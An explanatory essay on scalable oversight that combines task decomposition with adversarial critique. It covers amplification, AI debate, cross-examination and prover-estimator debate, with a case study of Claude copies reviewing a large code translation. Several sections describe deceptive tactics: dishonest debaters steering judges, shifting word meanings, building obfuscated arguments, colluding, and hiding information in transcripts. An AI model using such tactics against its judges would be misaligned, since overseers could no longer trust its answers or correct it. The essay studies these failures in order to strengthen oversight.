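# Oversight designs that combine task decomposition with adversarial critique

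## The two protections and what each leaves open

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Developers train such systems largely through feedback from a judge, which is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The judge rates an output, and the rating determines the reward from which the system learns. If the judge cannot tell good work from bad, the system learns to produce work that looks good to the judge.

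Several proposals try to help the judge by combining two protections. Task decomposition splits a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it, and keeps splitting until each is small enough to judge. Adversarial critique rewards one AI for finding flaws in what another AI produced. Some designs combine the two in a debate between AIs. Others use trained assistants, as in recursive reward modeling, where assistants that learned from human feedback help people give feedback on harder tasks. The question for all of these designs is whether critique catches errors that decomposition misses, or whether the combination fails whenever either one fails.

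### A change too large to read

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the change added 1,009,272 lines. At one line per second, eight hours a day, a person would need 35 days just to read the code, without checking it.

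Sumner, who works at Anthropic, read parts of the translation and otherwise relied on both protections. For each of the 1,448 files, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two more copies looked only for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another copy applied the fixes. The reviewers caught real bugs, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code gave a library a block of memory to use later but freed the block immediately, so the library would have been working with freed memory.

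The finished program also passed Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks, but it still had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion runs in every build, while the Rust version is removed from the builds that users receive, along with any code inside it, and one of these assertions contained a step that the program needed.

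Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, and the team has since fixed them all. But Bun had an old version to compare against and a test suite that did not depend on the models. Questions of economic policy or new science usually have neither, so overseers must rely much more on the two protections.

### Decomposition: Amp(M) and its limit

Amplification turns decomposition into a training method. A person who cannot answer a hard question alone gets help from copies of the model, and the model then learns from the assisted answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the loop runs like this:

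1. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. M answers the subquestion. H poses another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. M trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it can later answer Q in one step.

At first M's answers are useless, so H can answer only easy questions. M learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones that M can answer. M learns to copy these answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions.

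Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs of a public transit system. A trimmed version:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful to passengers?
  - Which costs less?
    - What will each cost to build, judging by comparable projects?
    - What will each cost to maintain?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Suppose design A costs 3 billion to build and 2 billion to maintain, while design B costs 4 billion to build and 0.5 billion to maintain. Whoever answers the cost question only has to add these figures, which gives 5 billion for A and 4.5 billion for B. The person at the top then learns that B is half a billion cheaper, that A serves 40,000 more passengers a day, and that neither carries an unusual risk. That person still has to make a value judgment about whether the extra passengers are worth the extra money. The hope is that M learns such judgments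 along with the skill.

If training worked perfectly, M would end up answering exactly as Amp(M) does. The equation M = Amp(M) describes an endless tree of humans consulting humans, which Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so nobody could build HCH, but it serves as an ideal for reasoning about amplification. The equation does not fully specify that ideal. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* by paulfchristiano (2018), cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. In the extreme case where H merely repeats whatever M replies, every M satisfies the equation.

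The experiments show that the loop can work when good decompositions are available. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, M learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. But a hand-written algorithm split the problems in place of H, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

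### Critique: a one-round debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue before a human judge, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. In the shortest version, one AI, Alice, gives an answer, the other, Bob, replies once, and the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can correctly compare any two destinations, Alice can only be sure of winning by naming the best one, because otherwise Bob will name a better one. The judge can therefore find the best destination with a single comparison.

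In symbols, let H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge sides with Alice after question q, answer x and reply y. Alice has a winning answer if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some answer survives every possible reply. Without Bob the condition shrinks to ∃x H(q, x) = 1, and the judge must recognize a good answer unaided. Nobody checks every reply, of course. The failure of one strong opponent stands in for all of them, which is why the opponent has to be strong.

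The protection from adversarial critique depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it is true as an empirical question. One round of debate may also be too short. In a debate about where to go on vacation, the judge might prefer Bob's suggestion of Bali without knowing that the passport will not arrive in time, and Alice, the opposing debater, needs another turn to point this out. Bob may then answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

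The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the first won 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but neither program could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence, not false testimony.

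### Where decomposition fails by itself

Some questions may not divide into parts. Hubinger raises the possibility that hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people working on subquestions cannot reproduce. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem whole. They reply that efficiency does not matter much, because if ten copies together do 10% better than one, M still has something better than itself to learn from. That seems right where partial progress is possible, but it does not help with a question whose parts are worthless until someone considers them all together.

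Small errors also add up. In one of the puzzles, assisted answers were slightly less accurate than M's own answers to questions one level simpler, because each assisted answer depends on several simpler answers being correct. As a hypothetical example, if a conclusion rests on 64 independent subanswers that are each right 99% of the time, all 64 are right only about 53% of the time. How much this matters depends on the conclusion, since one small mistake barely changes an average of 64 numbers but may invalidate a 64-step proof.

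Steps that are each sound can still produce a bad whole, and checking each step more carefully would not fix this. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation that involves chance, in which a dishonest AI could pick the random outcome at every step so that each step is plausible but the final result is almost impossible. For example, it could make a coin land heads twenty times in a row, which has odds of about one in a million, and a checker who saw only one toss would have no reason to object. Bun's translation had the same problem without any dishonesty. It copied an old off-by-one error that had been unreachable, and it left in a placeholder number that cut the file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, and the old error could now crash the program.

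The AIs that answer the subquestions might also work together against the person who combines their answers. Dung and Mai (2025) raise this worry about amplification in the text of *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, but their summary table lists the method as free of both deception and collusion.

### Where critique fails by itself

A debater wins by convincing the judge, and a falsehood may be more convincing than the truth. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge strongly believes, Bob's refutation may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Training judges or having several vote might make the verdicts more accurate, but it is unknown whether they would be accurate enough.

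The critic can also miss the flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code, each with a security hole that a theorem prover had confirmed, and asked the model that wrote each piece to look for security holes in it. The models missed 19 of the 89 holes (21.3%).

Critics seem to do worse on longer work. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five small and mid-sized models review 150 code changes. They scored the reviews by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. The best model's score fell from 0.657 on changes under 10 lines to 0.043 on changes over 150 lines. In 19 of the changes, no model found anything. Length may not be the cause, however, because nearly all the short changes contained artificial bugs and all the long ones came from real projects, where a script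 guessed the flaw's location from the eventual fix. If length is the cause, that favors combining the two protections, since a critic would do better on the small pieces that decomposition produces.

Finally, the critic may find the flaw, but the judge may be unable to tell who is right. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake, and Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. Irving and colleagues hope the dispute can narrow to an inference that a layperson can check by its form alone, though they expect readers to feel uneasy about that. An obfuscated argument is worse, because it is a false argument split so that both sides know a flaw exists but neither can feasibly find it.

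### Backups or links in a chain

Two imperfect protections can be very safe together, depending on whether harm requires both to fail or only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that decomposition fails 10% of the time and critique 20% of the time, independently. If harm requires both to fail, the combination fails in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. If it requires only one to fail, the combination fails in 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 28% of cases, which is worse than either protection alone.

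The 2% figure is correct only if decomposition and critique fail independently. How well critique works as a backup depends on how often it fails when decomposition has already failed. The table, again with invented numbers, keeps the 10% and the 20% fixed and varies only this overlap.

| When decomposition has failed, critique also fails | Backups fail | Chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time (independent) | 2% | 28% |
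| 60% of the time | 6% | 24% |
| always | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, critique adds nothing as a backup. Dung and Mai make the same point with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail together.

There are good reasons to expect mistakes to overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, since people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern across twelve AI models. A majority vote among five programs provided less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have given. *The Specification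 as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which two reviewers with the same blind spots miss about as much as one reviewer alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a problem for plans to have strong models check each other.

Using a different model as critic may help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Two reviews by the model that had written the documents and programs found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than a more independent one. Song also could not verify some of the same-model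 records.

Even a critic with entirely different blind spots can depend on the decomposition being sound. It can catch a bad decomposition if it sees the whole answer and is allowed to object to how the question was split. If it sees only the pieces, whatever the split hides from the judge is also hidden from the critic. Critique can also depend on decomposition when the judge can assess a criticism only by decomposing it further.

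### Four tests for a proposal

Hubinger judges each proposal on four criteria, two about safety and two about competitiveness. The safety criteria are outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that truly pursued the training objective, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained model does pursue it.

Decomposition and critique mostly serve outer alignment, because they improve the answers and verdicts that training rewards. A model might still learn to behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Dung and Mai list this dangerous generalization as a weakness of both debate and amplification, so it could cause both to fail together, even if one is meant to back up the other. Hubinger therefore pairs these methods with others that target the model itself, such as tools for reading its internal computation, or relaxed adversarial training, which penalizes unacceptable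 behavior under described kinds of input without requiring the exact input.

The other two questions matter because developers may pass over a safe method that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The first is training competitiveness, or whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. The second is performance competitiveness, or whether the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question in the puzzle experiments, which makes training less competitive, and Dung and Mai expect a far greater training burden if people must split every task by hand. Performance would be less competitive if trees of people cannot match flashes of insight. Most of debate's extra work happens during training, since the finished system can answer without holding the debate.

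## Recursive debate over decomposed claims

One round of debate can settle a question like where to go on vacation, but harder questions also need decomposition. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate over a large code change. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing it. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation, so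 the judge only has to check the version.

### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with the problem of counting primes. For a small example, suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20. There are actually eight, and Bob knows the true counts.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 |
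| 1–10 | 5 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the total above it, and then checks whether 9 is prime. Because 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if the total is wrong and the parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. Each dispute halves the range, so about 60 disputes would settle a count over a billion billion numbers.

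The judge never checks how many primes lie between 11 and 20. The evidence for Alice's count is that Bob, who is trying to win, chose not to dispute it. The full reason for an answer is a tree of possible disputes far too large to read, and the debate follows one path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still estimate which of two professionals is better by watching one game.

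Recursive debate works only if a debater loses when any one of their claims is shown to be false. Human debating contests instead penalize a team for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find the rule for recursive debate unnatural. A judge who hears one moving point and one misleading point may still believe the moving one after the misleading one is exposed.

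Recursive debate requires less of people than amplification does. In amplification, a person has to think of useful subquestions, which may be beyond human ability. In recursive debate, one AI proposes subclaims, another decides which one matters, and a person judges the claim that remains.

### What unlimited debaters could do

Irving and colleagues measure how much debate helps a judge using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

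- Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P.
- If one AI proposes solutions and the judge checks them, the pair can settle the problems in NP. These are like sudoku puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to check.
- If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

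PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP. It includes counting the primes in an exponentially large range and playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly. The proof extends the formula for a one-round debate by adding turns:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge sides with her. Every PSPACE problem can be expressed as a formula of this kind, so for every such problem there is a judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

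The theorem assumes perfect play, which can take unlimited computation. Bob always knew which half of the range held the false count, but for numbers up to 2ⁿ, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With 200-bit numbers, that is about 10³⁰ steps, more than Bob could finish. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take it to show that the judge need not limit the debaters.

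Counting is also unusually well suited to recursive debate because the parts combine by addition. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether disputing one consideration at a time gives the right answer when a conclusion depends on weighing many kinds of evidence together.

### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AIs (*Writeup*). They took their questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, before a judge who did not understand it. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

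At first the debaters exchanged short free-form messages. This did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, because the dishonest debater could steer away from the weak part of the argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether varying the iceberg's density would change the answer. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return.

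The team therefore made the recursion explicit. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

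Each fix exposed another trick. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the later work, the rules had grown considerably.

| What the dishonest debater does | The rule against it |
|---|---|
| Steers away from weak points | Each round is about one disputed claim |
| Makes true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
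| Quibbles over whether a claim is strictly true | The judge picks the better of two answers |
| Keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next dispute costs points |
| Overstates a probability | Debaters maximize a score for accuracy, not their chance of winning |
| Changes what a word means | Cross-examination |

The rule about probabilities matters because overconfidence usually looks good. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look slightly more accurate whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. A logarithmic score removes this advantage. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

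### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to stop. Suppose Alice supports the false count of five primes up to 10 by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first claim, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5; if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. The second claim is true only if "between" includes 5, but on that reading the total counts 5 twice.

Bob could expose this small trick by asking what "between" means. Exposing ambiguity was much harder in the physics debates. "The displacement of the iceberg" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice and the air bubble together. A dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Explaining the switch took more words than the honest debater had, and judges often could not follow the explanation.

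Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy has no record of which part of the argument was attacked later, so it cannot adjust the claim's meaning to avoid the attack. The honest debater can then attack the step that is false under the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers vary, show the judge the contradiction.

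Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team used substitutes. In one version, a surprised debater could replay the debate from the earlier round. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds would answer the question, though the team had not tested this version when it published the rules. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured rise in correct verdicts.

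The experiment with handwritten digits also suggests that commitment helps. When the liar could win with any wrong digit instead of having to name one in advance, the honest program's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a computation's memory is too large to describe in the whole transcript. Alice can only describe its state at the halfway point vaguely, and Bob cannot tell which half contains the error. But Bob can ask copies of Alice, saved at the start, about any single bit of memory at any step. If the copies answer from one fixed history of the computation, Alice has in effect committed to that history without writing it down. The history contains a false step, and Bob can steer the debate to it. If Alice later contradicts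 the history, Bob can quote a copy's answer.

This result also assumes unlimited debaters, each able to predict the other's answers because both are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game might have no stable solution, because a debater would want to be unpredictable to an opponent that is its own copy while still agreeing with the other copies on its own side.

### Flaws that nobody can find

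Elizabeth Barnes ran into a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes reasoned that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a plausible argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that the distances differed. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

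This was an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, and Barnes and Christiano give four further conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach one of them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
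- The honest debater cannot convince the judge that, if the honest argument contained a flaw, the opponent would have been able to find it.

The last condition exists because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. A dishonest debater can claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides and cannot tell which is justified.

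Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Their recipe is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and, if false, should be substantial enough to help prove the wrong answer. The dishonest debater argues for the subclaim and then repeats the recipe. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many useful false premises.

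The trick works exactly in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If Alice keeps splitting every claim in a similar way, ten rounds in total produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false.

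Such arguments have appeared in human debates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that training AIs on recursive debate could produce them too. But the human evidence has gaps. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply under the post was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### A number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. Nobody had factored it when they wrote. Suppose Alice claims it is prime.

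Bob can show that this is false without finding a factor. One simple test uses Fermat's little theorem, which implies that 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime N. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation did not involve the factors 3 or 5. Computers can run tests like this quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers is so much harder that encryption systems have long relied on the difficulty.

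Alice then offers a decomposition. If RSA-2048 has factors, one of them is no larger than its square root, so it is enough to rule out the numbers up to there. Alice cuts that range at a point X and makes two claims:

1. No number below X is a factor.
2. No number from X up to the square root is a factor.

Alice chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on each side. One claim must be false, and Bob has to choose which to dispute. If he could always choose correctly, he could narrow the range to a single number in about a thousand choices and factor RSA-2048. He can't do that, so he guesses which claim is false.

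Each guess has a 50% chance of keeping the factor in the disputed range, so the chance that it is still there is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. Eventually the debaters reach a single number. The judge divides by it, finds a remainder, and sees that Alice's last claim is true. Alice wins the debate without knowing the factors either.

Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument. To show that the test is reliable, Bob offers a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test correct. Alice replies that either the lemma or the proof must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in Alice's.

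Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in Bob's proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while Bob's failure to find the false interval would mean very little. Their physics arguments were more worrying because the honest ones looked similar to the dishonest ones. Two honest argument trees each contained about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

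### Why critique cannot search the tree

Before Alice splits the claim, Bob has a good criticism. The number fails a primality test, so he knows the conclusion is false. At the bottom of the tree, the judge could recognize the false claim with one division. But neither Bob nor the judge can find the path from the conclusion to that claim.

More decomposition makes the problem worse, because every round of splitting doubles the number of places where the flaw could be while the debate still examines only one. Following a single branch is also what let 60 disputes settle a count over a billion billion numbers, but it fails when Bob has to guess which branch is false. Here a bad decomposition disables the critique that was supposed to catch it, so critique depends on good decomposition and can't serve as a backup for it.

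The counting problem shows that partial knowledge may not be enough. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate most larger ones. Alice adds a few extra items to a true total and spreads them over the two halves. The excess in each half is smaller than the error in Bob's estimate, so he must guess which half to dispute. If Alice adds eight items and the debaters halve the range 20 times, the last range contains an added item in only about one in 131,000 debates.

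Checking at random works better when an argument is robust. If a conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of its subclaims are false, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding a false one. If one false subclaim in a million is enough to make the conclusion false, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws, and they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for provably correct debate, though later protocols avoid them when the decomposition is stable enough.

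Readers of the *Debate update* post suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. This works only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano expect debate between debaters of limited power to settle only problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker. Debate would then lose most of the power that recursion seemed to add over simply checking a proof.

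Amplification has the same weakness. A decomposition may contain questions that the model cannot answer, and a person who sees only the combined result cannot always tell whether the decomposition is good without examining every part of it.

### Debate without the tree

Debate may be useful even if large trees are untrustworthy. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) defends it without assuming factored cognition, the idea that hard questions break down into pieces a person can check. Demski worries that the judge in recursive debate is supposed to believe any claim the opponent does not challenge. This is reasonable if at least one debater is honest, but early in training both may be lying.

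Demski assumes instead that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation that would convince a person that the proposal is bad. A dishonest defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on. The judge assesses each statement on its merits as it arrives. A debater gains 1 point for apparently defeating the previous statement and loses 2 points when the opponent defeats the debater's own statement. Either debater can concede at any time.

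In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100 they found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second says the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes.

The unequal scores are meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a losing debater considers a dishonest reply that will fail if the opponent gets another turn, and let p be the chance that the debate ends first. If defeat deducted 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always positive. With a 2-point deduction, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

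The argument for this version of debate supports a weaker claim, covering NP but not PSPACE, because the judge has to be able to check the winning answer, such as a short delivery route. The extra rounds protect the judge from manipulation but don't help the judge evaluate answers that would otherwise be too hard to check. Demski suggests recovering some of that ability by letting judges consult debaters from an earlier stage of training.

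Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the penalty could discourage honest debaters from replying. If the first AI lies, the second may concede because it expects to lose 2 points to another lie. Shah also argued that if honest arguments have convincing defeaters too, no scoring rule based on the judge can separate honesty from dishonesty. Demski largely accepted this and added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer the unequal scores. The remaining hope was that lies are harder to find than honest replies during training, even if a sufficiently clever debater could always find one.

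Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether Demski's defeaters removed the need for a decomposition tree. Shah distinguished a strong form of factored cognition, in which a person can find the decomposition, from a weak form, in which a checkable decomposition exists but a person may not be able to find it. Amplification needs the strong form, while debate needs only the weak form and debaters who can find the tree. Shah argued that Demski's defeaters already imply the weak form. Demski offered a counterexample, the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. "Fish" might be true even though no argument could establish it, so a tree may not exist for every true answer even if bad arguments have defeaters. Shah agreed that the defeaters do not imply the weak form.

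Another commenter, who had worked on the debate rules, objected that a judge who never trusts unchecked claims would need exponentially many debates to settle a question whose explanation is exponentially large. Demski replied that the proposal was only for NP-like problems. That restriction may not give up much, since another reply in the thread says obfuscated arguments probably keep ordinary debate from going much beyond NP anyway.

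Demski's assumption does not by itself solve the problem of obfuscation, because a defeater can exist without anyone being able to find it. Alice's argument about RSA-2048, for example, has a conclusive defeater, the factor itself. Judging statements on their merits would still help Bob, who could answer with the primality test instead of having to pick an interval. It would help much less in the physics debates, where an expert may know from solving many similar problems that an argument is wrong but have no short explanation for the judge.

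## Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments defeat recursive debate because Bob has to choose a branch of the tree without knowing which one contains the flaw. One remedy is to drop the tree and make Alice write out the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, a later design, keeps the tree but lets Bob estimate how likely each branch is to be false instead of choosing one.

### Writing out the whole argument

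Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, took the first route. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Lawyers could check every passage, but not for every training example. In doubly-efficient debate they check one step:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Where the task calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
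2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice loses if it is wrong and wins if it is right.

Bob can find any mistake by reading the argument, because each step is simple enough for a person to check and the model assumes that both AIs can predict human judgments. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs computation of order T log T, which is little more than the task itself requires. The number of human judgments does not depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

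A second version of the protocol handles judgments on which people may disagree. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study as clearly flawed. She states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

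This version needs a limit on how far small errors can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a task K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. K is 1 if the final probability is the average of 1,000 judgments, but it can be as high as 1,000 if all of them must be favorable. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the second task would need on the order of a million, and reading all 1,000 steps would take less work. Even at K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million answers about the disputed step, although researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs of this kind.

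*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one AI can convince the judge without an opponent if a few wrong human answers would not change the result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win a doubly-efficient debate with acceptably accurate estimates and still use the remaining leeway to hide information in the transcript.

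The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that someone must be able to write out a transcript of the argument in which a person could check every step, and that transcript may be far too long. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. The AI can apply the rule in a few steps, but a justification that people could check might be as long as the training data.

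Reintroducing recursion would save work, but it could also allow obfuscated arguments again. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps that the AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full transcript has a million steps. If Alice writes only the first 1,000 and then expands the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. The risk of obfuscation returns because some of the first 1,000 steps may be claims that neither AI can verify directly.

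The post suggests that Bob might test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the example of the number nobody can factor, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since he knows the answer, he could expose a bluff. A commenter replied that the copy could simply say it doesn't know. For some problems, Bob also cannot feasibly make a realistic test question whose answer he knows.

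### Probabilities instead of a choice

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a different solution in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. The announcement and the 2025 preprint behind it defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the preprint's main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the definition and the theorem, and the rules and results below follow that version.

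Alice starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the next round begins with her saying in which direction Bob's probability for it is wrong.

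After d rounds of splitting, the judge rules on the remaining claim. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judge to assess.

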